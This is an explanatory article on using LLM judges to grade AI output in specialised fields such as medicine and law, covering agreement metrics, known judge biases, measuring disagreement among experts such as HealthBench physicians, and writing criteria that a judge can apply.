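# Using LLM judges in specialised fields where expert time is scarce

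## Why expert review runs short and what an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or compares work against stated criteria. Developers and researchers use LLM judges mostly to grade the output of other AI systems, such as an answer to a clinician's question, a contract summary or a literature review. In medicine, law and research, few people are qualified to grade that output, so evaluators increasingly have a judge do most of the grading and use their experts' time to check the judge. They measure the judge's verdicts against expert labels, which are the verdicts of qualified people.

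### The shortage

A program can mark some AI output without an expert, for example by comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key. For translation and summarisation, researchers long relied on BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that count how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. Such methods work where the right answer has a predictable form. But two sound replies to a question about blood pressure may share few words, while a reply that copies the reference but drops a "not" scores almost perfectly. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes these metrics as fast and reproducible but poorly suited to open-ended text and to judgments that depend on context.

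Qualified people are expensive. An oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). For the Japanese medical benchmark *JHealthBench-L* (2026), physicians received about 11,000 yen per case just to write and review the test cases, and each case was planned to take an hour. Experts also tire of the work. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. The teaching experts reported fatigue with repetitive tasks, and the team eventually combined expert review with the developers' own judgment and LLM scores.

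Experts also have to repeat the work. Each label belongs to one particular answer, so when a developer changes the model or rewrites the prompt, the old labels describe answers that the system no longer gives. Even a modest benchmark can require many labels. Grading 18 models on JHealthBench-L took more than 160,000 verdicts, which would take a physician about 2,700 hours at a minute each. The benchmark's main LLM grader produced about 7,300 verdicts an hour on a single graphics processor, and a second grader, which the team rented from a commercial provider, cost $28.70 in total. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, presents judges as a way to monitor systems at a scale clinicians cannot reach, not as a replacement for clinicians.

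### What a judge receives and returns

The evaluator assembles a prompt that contains the task, the answer under review and the grading criteria. The prompt may also include a reference answer that an expert has written or approved. The model then generates text, from which a program extracts the verdict. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, distinguish three kinds of output: the result, an explanation of it, and suggestions for improving the work. Only the result enters the statistics, though an explanation can help an expert see where a verdict went wrong.

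A reference answer can greatly reduce an LLM judge's errors. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with candidate answers shown in two orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand, the failures fell to 3. The model could solve some of the problems it misgraded, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

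An ordinary LLM judge can use only its prompt and what it learned in training. If neither contains the current prescribing information for a drug, the judge cannot reliably tell whether a dose is right. You et al. use the term "agent-as-a-judge" for systems that carry out explicit checks before they decide, such as searching for documents or running code.

Evaluators ask for the verdict in three main formats:

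- **Single score.** The judge grades one answer on a scale, for instance from 0 to 5. This is simple and scales well, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that scores may shift when the judge model changes.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems: 8 systems make 28 pairs, and 20 make 190. Some evaluators have the judge rank a whole list instead.
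- **Checklist.** The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The full set of criteria with its scoring rules is a rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), for example, applies seven criteria to chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, among them whether the reply validates a delusion.

A judge's results in one format do not convert reliably into another. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet fail to choose A when it sees the two together. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. An evaluator who has tested a judge on single scores still has to test its comparisons before relying on them.

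### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which judge and expert give the same verdict, but it can mislead badly. If experts find 90 out of 100 answers acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time while missing all 10 bad answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

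κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall rates of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" but assigned the verdicts at random. The judge in the example accepts 100% of answers and the experts accept 90%, so p_e = 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0, the level expected by chance, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

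Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable work that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable work that it rejects. Their average is balanced accuracy. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of items on which the judge and the expert both gave that verdict, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times the expert did. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

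The table shows these measures for the judge that accepts everything and for a second judge, which wrongly rejects 10 of the 90 good answers but catches 8 of the 10 bad ones.

| Measure | Accepts everything | Catches 8 of 10 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 89% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 84% |
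| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Percentage agreement ranks the useless judge first. Kappa and macro F1 rank the judges correctly here, but both depend on the mix of good and bad work in the sample. If half the answers were bad and the second judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would rise from 0.51 to 0.69. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend the measure named in their paper's title, *Balanced Accuracy*. In their example, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and the other 57%, but the second scored higher on percentage agreement, F1 and macro F1 because it raised fewer false alarms.

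Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, when the aim is accuracy against a known truth. In specialised fields the truth is often less settled, and an expert label is a professional opinion. Kappa is useful here because an evaluator can also compute it between two experts and compare the result with the kappa between the judge and an expert. Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, although passing a dangerous answer is usually worse than rejecting a safe one. Evaluators with a particular use in mind should look at sensitivity and specificity separately.

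Verbal labels for kappa also need care, because they differ between scales. On the common scale of Landis and Koch, values from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial", though *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out that the two called their own cut-offs arbitrary. McHugh, whose stricter scale appears in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, calls 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate", arguing that laboratories and clinics cannot tolerate so much error. In the psychosis study, a Gemini judge reached a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but "moderate" on McHugh's.

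For graded scores and rankings, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the judge and the experts place the work in a similar order. Kendall's tau, a common version for rankings, is the share of item pairs that the two raters order alike minus the share they order differently. Correlation does not detect a constant error, so a judge that scores every answer two points higher than the experts do still correlates perfectly with them. The judge bias is the judge's average score minus the experts' average score for the same work, which is two points in this example.

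### Known biases

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as the order and length of the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the judges could not declare a tie. The effect of length varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that a Llama judge favoured padded answers, a Claude judge marked them down and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

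The third bias, self-preference, is a judge's tendency to favour output from itself or its own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. Every model placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it persisted when the researchers removed the rubric or revealed the names. Their physician review is incomplete, so the study shows how much the judges differ but not which is closest to clinicians. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) includes specialists' ratings. In that study, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its Kendall's tau with the specialists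 was −0.20.

Other tests have had more mixed results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang et al., 2026) examined 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 showed no measurable bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among its frontier judges. The size and even the direction of the bias evidently depend on the model and the test, so the simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the systems it grades.

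### From general chat to specialist work

Confidence in LLM judges goes back largely to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers from six models to 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, coding and the humanities, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, say which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with these people in 85% of comparisons, while the people agreed with one another in 81%. Both figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers. With those included, agreement was 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were most unequal.

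Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared an LLM judge with human experts in two specialist fields. They wrote 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where random choice would give 50%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement to 68% and 64%.

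GPT-4 agreed 80% of the time under the ordinary prompt with the lay people who also took part, ten per field. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned the model largely on lay people's preferences. The written explanations are consistent with this. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts wanted short, plain answers that would not overwhelm a client, and it overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful. Agreement also varied by criterion. Under the expert prompt, agreement with the psychologists stayed at 80% on accuracy but fell from 70% to 40% on clarity, though each figure is based on only about ten questions.

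The study is small, and its judge, GPT-4, is several generations behind the models that Ansari and colleagues tested in 2026, so its percentages are a poor guide to how a current judge would score. Its design remains useful because it also measured inter-expert agreement, or how often two qualified people give the same verdict on the same work. Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. With the expert prompt, GPT-4 fell seven or eight points short of those rates, whereas a comparison with perfect agreement would exaggerate the gap to thirty-odd points.

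## Measuring how far experts agree with one another

An evaluator should measure how often experts agree with one another before testing a judge, because their disagreement limits how high any judge can score. Suppose two experts give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 answers. A judge gives one verdict per answer, so it contradicts one of them on each of those 30. Even if it matches both experts on the other 70, its agreement with each of them averages only 85%. A judge that scores 80% on this criterion is therefore close to the maximum, whereas the same score on a criterion where the experts always agree would mean one error in five. Without knowing how often the experts agree, the evaluator cannot tell whether to replace the judge or revise the criterion.

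*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded LLM answers about health. Panels generally had five or fewer members, and many researchers wrote their own rubrics. One of the main limitations the studies reported was the subjectivity of the graders.

### Drawing up a subjectivity profile

A subjectivity profile records how far experts in a field agree on each criterion and why they differ where they do. Drawing one up takes four steps:

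1. Collect answers from the system under evaluation, including some of middling quality. Experts rarely differ over plainly good or bad answers, so an easy sample makes every criterion look settled.
2. Have at least two experts, and preferably three or more, grade the same answers on every criterion without conferring. Show each expert a few answers twice, some weeks apart, to see how often they change their own verdicts.
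3. Calculate agreement separately for each criterion.
4. Ask the experts to explain their verdicts on the answers where they differed.

A small sample is enough to identify the criteria on which experts agree least, but not to rank the rest. If two experts agree on 40 of 50 answers, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps for mental health. Three psychiatrists graded 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented user messages. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising. Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, then gave an interview. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in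 scores that comes from real differences between the answers, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Criterion | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
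| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |

On the scale that the researchers used, an ICC below 0.40 is "poor" and one of 0.75 or more is "excellent". Averaging ratings from more experts raises the ICC. At these levels of agreement, reaching 0.75 would take 8 psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries.

The ICC also falls when the answers are similar, because experts then have little real difference to detect. This may partly explain the result here, since the three scores for an answer typically lay only about half a point from their average. An evaluator should therefore report the size of the disagreement in points alongside the ICC.

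A single overall agreement figure can hide criteria on which experts agree less. Deschepper (2026) found that experts who graded AI-written clinical letters agreed well on the overall score but less well on individual items. Agreement can also vary with the system that wrote the answers. In the psychiatrists' study, disagreement about boundaries was larger for GPT-5's answers (0.92 points) than for Grok-4's (0.76), so an agreement profile based on one system's answers may not fit another's.

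### Why experts disagree

Psychologists who study professional judgment use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies to medicine a classification from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book on the subject. Level noise is variation between different people's average scores, while pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases.

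If one expert scores every answer a point below a colleague, the difference is level noise, which an evaluator can remove by subtracting each expert's average score. Two experts with the same average can still disagree because one prefers cautious answers and the other prefers direct ones. This is pattern noise, and subtracting averages does not remove it.

Pattern noise can be stable or temporary. Temporary pattern noise, called occasion noise, comes from fatigue, time pressure and similar conditions, and can be large even among specialists. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who re-read the same breast biopsies after six months repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells.

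It helps evaluators to distinguish between causes of disagreement that call for different remedies. The easiest cause to find is a lenient or harsh rater. The three psychiatrists' average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The most lenient scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons, lower in 15% and the same in 33%.

Sometimes experts agree on the direction of a verdict and differ only in its strength. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 15 clinicians grade health content on ten criteria, using a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Across four tasks, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 31% to 53% of the time. When the researchers merged the ratings into "agree" and "disagree", the range rose to 59% to 80%. Part of that rise is automatic, because chance agreement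 is more likely with fewer categories, but an evaluator may need only a yes-or-no verdict.

A second cause of disagreement is an unclear criterion. On boundaries, the strictest psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 answers 2. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The strictest gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the most lenient scored 4.

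Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that no rubric could remove. But the criterion combined two requirements, "states that it is an AI" and "suggests professional help", which an evaluator could separate. Experts would probably agree on whether an answer does each of these things, and would disagree only about whether it must do the first. Narrow criteria can work in this field. In the psychosis study, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, clinicians helped to write the seven criteria and human raters reached substantial agreement, although the raters were not clinicians.

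Experts also disagree when the case leaves out something they need to know. One of the psychiatrists explained that the same reply could suit one patient and harm another, so a rater has to picture the patient: "I might imagine a different person than you do." The messages didn't mention age, access to care or support at home, so two experts with identical standards could assume different details and reach opposite verdicts.

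The last cause of disagreement is that experts have different professional priorities. One psychiatrist first checked whether an answer could hurt someone and generally passed it if it could not. Another failed answers that were safe but cold, because the user might close the chat and never seek help. The third cared most about whether the answer suited the user's culture. All three approaches are recognised in psychiatry, and the psychiatrists would still rank their priorities differently if they knew more about the user.

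An evaluator can identify a harsh rater from the scores alone, but can rarely tell the other three causes apart without asking the experts why they scored as they did. An expert who answers "it depends on whether she is pregnant" has found a detail missing from the case, while one who answers "I wasn't sure this counted as a referral" has found a vague criterion.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

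The largest analysis of these causes is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). It uses the published physician verdicts from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments of "met" or "not met" on 34 criteria. These judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer in one conversation checked against one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

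In HealthBench, physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce about 65% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only a little under 0.4. The benchmark's automated grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

To find the sources of variation, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. Their statistical model treats each verdict as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the physician's leniency, an adjustment for how easy the criterion is to meet, and a remainder. The model then estimates how much each adjustment varies.

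| Source of variation in verdicts | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

Level noise was therefore small. The researchers identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, but excluding their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The contrast with the three psychiatrists may come from the grading format. A physician deciding whether an answer meets one stated requirement has less room to be lenient than a psychiatrist choosing among five grades of empathy.

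The remainder of the variance includes more than disagreement among physicians, because the model has no term for the answer itself. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between those answers still goes into the remainder.

Roughly a quarter of the remainder, estimated from the published figures, consists of differences between answers on which physicians agreed. If each verdict is coded 1 or 0, a pair has a variance of 0.5 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, or about three quarters of the 0.148 remainder. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the whole remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise, which overstates the disagreement.

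The remainder after that quarter is still the largest part of the variation, but the data cannot be used to divide it further. No physician graded the same case twice, so a stable difference of opinion cannot be distinguished from a passing lapse. Only two physicians graded each of 94% of the cases, so when they disagreed, nobody can tell whether their colleagues would divide evenly or whether one of the two holds a rare view.

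Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled which cases physicians disagreed on. The criterion being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Some criteria were much easier to meet than others, but all were disputed at fairly similar rates, from 19% for the group about hedging to 30% for the group about seeking context. Value-laden wording was associated with slightly more disagreement than factual or procedural wording, but explained about 1% of the variation. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) classified the wording, and they agreed only moderately with one another. Rewriting a badly worded criterion may still help, since the study covered one benchmark's 34 criteria, which may include few really bad ones.

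Physicians differed most on borderline answers. Where fewer than half of the verdicts were "met", they disagreed on 38.5% of cases, compared with 1.9% where more than 94% were "met". Part of this difference is arithmetic, because physicians can't disagree often when nearly all their verdicts are "met". When the researchers estimated an answer's quality without using those verdicts, quality was still related to disagreement but explained only 3% of the variation.

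The most useful result concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The classification covered 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases disputed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement (the ratio of disputed to undisputed cases) were 2.55 times as high in the last group as in the first. Genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). This may be because HealthBench's graders were deciding whether an answer met a criterion, not which treatment was best. Physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer states that the evidence is uncertain.

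This comparison uses different prompts instead of testing the same prompt with and without the missing facts, so something else about the vague prompts may account for part of the gap. The categories also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. An evaluator can run the stronger test with little effort by adding the missing details to a few disputed cases and having experts grade them again.

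A program that could pick out disputed cases in advance would save expert time, but Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in predicting them. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen disputed case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5. A model that used features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58. Models that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored about 0.48.

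One reason is probably that disagreement depends on how a particular answer fits a particular criterion, which neither text length nor general meaning captures. Another is the small number of graders. If physicians would divide evenly on a case, two of them will agree half the time, and the data will count the case as undisputed. If 90% of physicians hold one view, two of them will split 18% of the time. With only two votes per case, a method that predicts real controversy will look less accurate than it is. The study did not test an LLM that reads and reasons about each case, which might do better than these methods. For now, an evaluator has to find disputes by having more than one expert grade the same work.

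### How often doctors disagree in ordinary practice

Doctors disagreed at similar rates long before they began grading AI output. Borgohain and Mariathas cite disagreement rates of about 30% to 40% in radiology. They also cite a large test in which pathologists' diagnoses of breast biopsies matched those of a reference panel 75% of the time overall, 96% of the time for invasive cancer and 48% of the time for atypia. The test deliberately included many borderline biopsies, so the overall rate understates agreement in routine practice.

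Pathologists estimate the share of lung tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1 to help doctors decide on immunotherapy. For *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists assessed 199 samples. All three agreed on 62% of them, and any two agreed 75% of the time. The 75% figure is slightly below the raw agreement in HealthBench, but the pathologists' kappa of 0.61 was well above that of HealthBench, where the many "met" verdicts make chance agreement common.

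Surgeons differ over what to do as well as what they see. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed on only five of them. When they considered the same cases later, at least 20% of the responses changed in 12 of the 19. More than 95% agreed on eight of the nine simpler control cases.

Psychiatry has some of the lowest agreement figures. For *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, researchers at eleven academic centres tested the diagnoses in a new edition of the profession's manual by having two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the kappa for major depression was only 0.28. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because patients' symptoms changed between interviews. David Kupfer, who led the manual's task force, told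 Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks.

Experts who grade AI output all read the same text, so their disagreements can't come from having seen different information. But they usually know far less about the patient than a treating clinician would, and they cannot ask for more details.

### Acting on the profile

The first repair is to fill the gaps in the cases, because this takes little work and has the best evidence behind it. For invented cases, the evaluator can add the details that experts asked for, such as the patient's age, current medicines or country. Real users' messages are often incomplete, and adding facts would make them less realistic, so the evaluator can instead give all the experts the same description of the likely user. If a good answer should ask for the missing facts, the evaluator can make that a separate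 criterion.

Next, the evaluator revises vague criteria by splitting any that combine several requirements and adding examples of answers that just pass and just fail. The experts then grade new answers. If agreement rises, the earlier disagreement was at least partly about wording. To correct for a harsh rater, the evaluator seldom needs to do more than discuss shared examples or, on a numerical scale, adjust for that rater's average.

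Some evaluators settle the remaining disagreements with an extra vote. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, two clinicians agreed on 60.6% of evaluations, and a third broke the tie on the rest. Consensus on potential harm was especially hard to reach. A tie-breaker is reasonable when one reviewer has overlooked something, but when the reviewers hold different professional views, the result depends mostly on who the third reviewer is.

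Averaging has a similar problem. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 4 for boundaries and another gives it 2, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues also doubt that more discussion would help. Their psychiatrists had already trained together, and further pressure to agree might produce conformity instead of better judgment. They tested only one training session with three people, so longer training might still reduce some of the disagreement.

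For disagreements that remain after the cases and criteria have been made clearer, they recommend that experts state their approach before grading and that evaluators keep every rating with the approach behind it. Each answer then has a spread of ratings, such as "two of three experts accept", and the evaluator can test a judge against that spread instead of a single label. A service with a narrow purpose may still need one standard. A crisis line, for example, could give more weight to experts whose approach fits its work, provided it says openly whose standard it has adopted.

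## Writing criteria that a judge can apply

Once experts have settled what they expect of an answer, the evaluator must include that standard in the judge's prompt. Experts can supply criteria, reference answers, and worked examples, which are answers they have graded and given reasons for. They write this material once, and the judge uses it on every answer it grades. Without it, the judge has to infer what a specialist would look for.

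*Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation* (Krolik, Mahal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worked examples and guidelines help an LLM judge. The dataset held 94 questions about patients' records, each with a reference answer and a reply from an in-house AI system. A medical team and GPT-4o each scored the replies from 0 to 3 on six criteria. When the prompt contained only the reference answers and definitions of the criteria, GPT-4o's scores differed from the team's by 1.20 points on average. Adding ten worked examples cut this difference to 0.94, and adding guidelines about which medical information matters most cut it to 0.62.

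The error on invented information fell from 1.54 to 0.65, but the error on completeness only from 1.19 to 0.90. The team based the guidelines on its review of GPT-4o's earlier verdicts on this dataset, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. Some of the remaining error comes from mistakes by the human graders. For example, they gave full marks to a list of asthma medicines that included benzonatate, a cough suppressant, while GPT-4o marked the list down.

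Guidelines and examples help some judges more than others. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom et al., 2026) reviews a study of 859 online counselling sessions in which detailed scoring guidelines raised the average correlation between LLM judges and human raters by about 24%. The best judge, GPT-4, still reached a correlation of only about 0.50. In another study the paper reviews, worked examples made GPT-4o worse at grading summaries of patient records. An evaluator should therefore compare the judge's results with and without examples.

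### Code or a judge

A program can check some criteria without an LLM, such as whether a number matches the record or whether a report has all its required sections. The program costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, used code alone to score nine models on 2,005 oncology questions. Each model had to return its answer in fixed fields, such as its decision, the next step and any information it still needed. The code compared these fields with a stored answer, using a dictionary of synonyms and a list of drug names to match, for example, the brand name Lonsurf to trifluridine/tipiracil. For some questions, it accepted a next step that shared enough words with the stored one and did not contradict it.

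Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the program's verdicts and endorsed 228 of 245, or 93%. They saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have raised agreement. Only nine of the verdicts in the sample were "incorrect".

The method depends on developers anticipating the acceptable answers. For the colorectal cancer cases, the stored answer was the treatment doctors gave in a published case report, so the program could mark a sound alternative as wrong. A single rubric can use code for criteria with a short list of right answers and an LLM judge for the rest.

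### One overall score or several narrow questions

Narrow questions let experts decide in advance what matters and how much, whereas asking for one overall score leaves those decisions to the judge. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a set of yes-or-no criteria for AI health assistants with an existing method that gave overall scores. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 with the criteria and 0.43 with the existing method. Some of the improvement may come from better criteria rather than the yes-or-no format.

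Researchers have found similar gains in law. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* describes a judge that separately checks whether a legal answer's content is accurate and relevant, and whether the answer covers the required points. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with experts' judgments, compared with 0.35 for a single LLM score. Enguehard (2025) reports in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* that splitting legal answers into small units of information brought the judge's assessments closer to experts' and helped human graders agree with one another.

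The narrowest criteria concern only what a text contains. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied how a doctor's suggestions influence an AI system's diagnosis in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They used GPT-5.1 as a judge to extract the diagnoses from each response and determine whether the system had repeated the doctor's suggestions. One clinician checked the judge's work. On every task, at least 95% of the items the judge reported were correct (precision), and it found at least 96% of the items it should have (recall).

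The researchers also needed to know how dangerous the repeated suggestions were, which is much harder to determine. They had clinicians rate 259 deliberately poor suggestions once, using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm, so GPT-5.1 only had to recognise those suggestions in more than 25,000 responses. Two clinicians independently rated 114 of the suggestions and agreed on 78% of them, so the reliability of the ratings was known.

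Narrow questions do not help if the judge cannot answer them. Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues tested LLM judges on short drilling reports that an AI system had generated from sensor data (*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*). They compared a single score, a weighted score over several criteria, and separate criterion scores that the evaluators combined outside the judge. They found that larger judges were more consistent, although the prompt and the method of combining scores still made a large difference. Smaller judges failed to keep track of numbers and technical terms even with structured criteria.

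Benzine and colleagues warn that structured prompts can "lock in" errors on individual criteria. For example, if a judge wrongly marks a pressure reading as correct, the weighted total includes that error. Evaluators should therefore compare the judge with experts on each criterion as well as on the total. Where the original sensor data are available, a program can check the numbers instead.

### General criteria or criteria for each case

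General criteria apply to every answer, so experts need to write them only once. But a criterion such as "mentions the important risks" leaves the judge to work out which risks matter for a particular patient, whereas case-specific criteria name those risks. A Rwandan medical evaluation used the same general rating scales throughout, while for HealthBench, another medical evaluation, physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations.

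*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 expert-written yes-or-no criteria for each case. GPT-5.1 receives the case, the answer and one criterion at a time, and any verdict the program cannot read counts as "not met". In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), an LLM judge gave the same verdict as experts about 80% of the time over 6,075 comparisons. Those comparisons came from only 12 hand-picked cases, and the 80% figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

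Case-specific criteria are especially useful for finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that judges can check what a clinical note contains but tend to miss what it leaves out. This may be why completeness improved least in the study by Krolik and colleagues. If an expert lists the facts a note must contain, the judge can look for each one instead of having to work out what is missing.

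The drawback is that writing so many criteria takes a lot of expert time. An LLM can draft them, with mixed results. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how rubrics written by clinicians and by OpenAI's o3 ranked the same AI-written clinical notes. In the first four experiments, two clinicians' rubrics produced more similar rankings (median Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician's and o3's did (0.34 to 0.44). In the last three, the rankings from a clinician's and o3's rubrics were at least as similar as those from two clinicians' rubrics (0.42 to 0.46, against 0.38 to 0.43). This was partly because the clinicians agreed less with each other, as the notes had improved and were harder to tell apart.

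Using an LLM to draft criteria seems most promising when the knowledge still comes from an expert. For the legal questions in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, an LLM extracted criteria from reference answers, and experts had to revise only about 12% of the criteria. By contrast, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites the ResearchRubrics benchmark, in which concrete examples improved the criteria but having an LLM expand them made them worse. An expert with an hour for each case could write a reference answer, have an LLM turn it into criteria, and correct the draft.

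### Two-way verdict or graded scale

A two-way verdict such as "met" or "not met" is not always more reliable than a five-point scale. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) tested AI systems that revise the rules on who may join a clinical trial. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each revision with the one the trial had adopted and gave it a score from 0 to 4 and a separate verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Ten experts graded 160 revisions, producing 200 pairs of expert and judge ratings.

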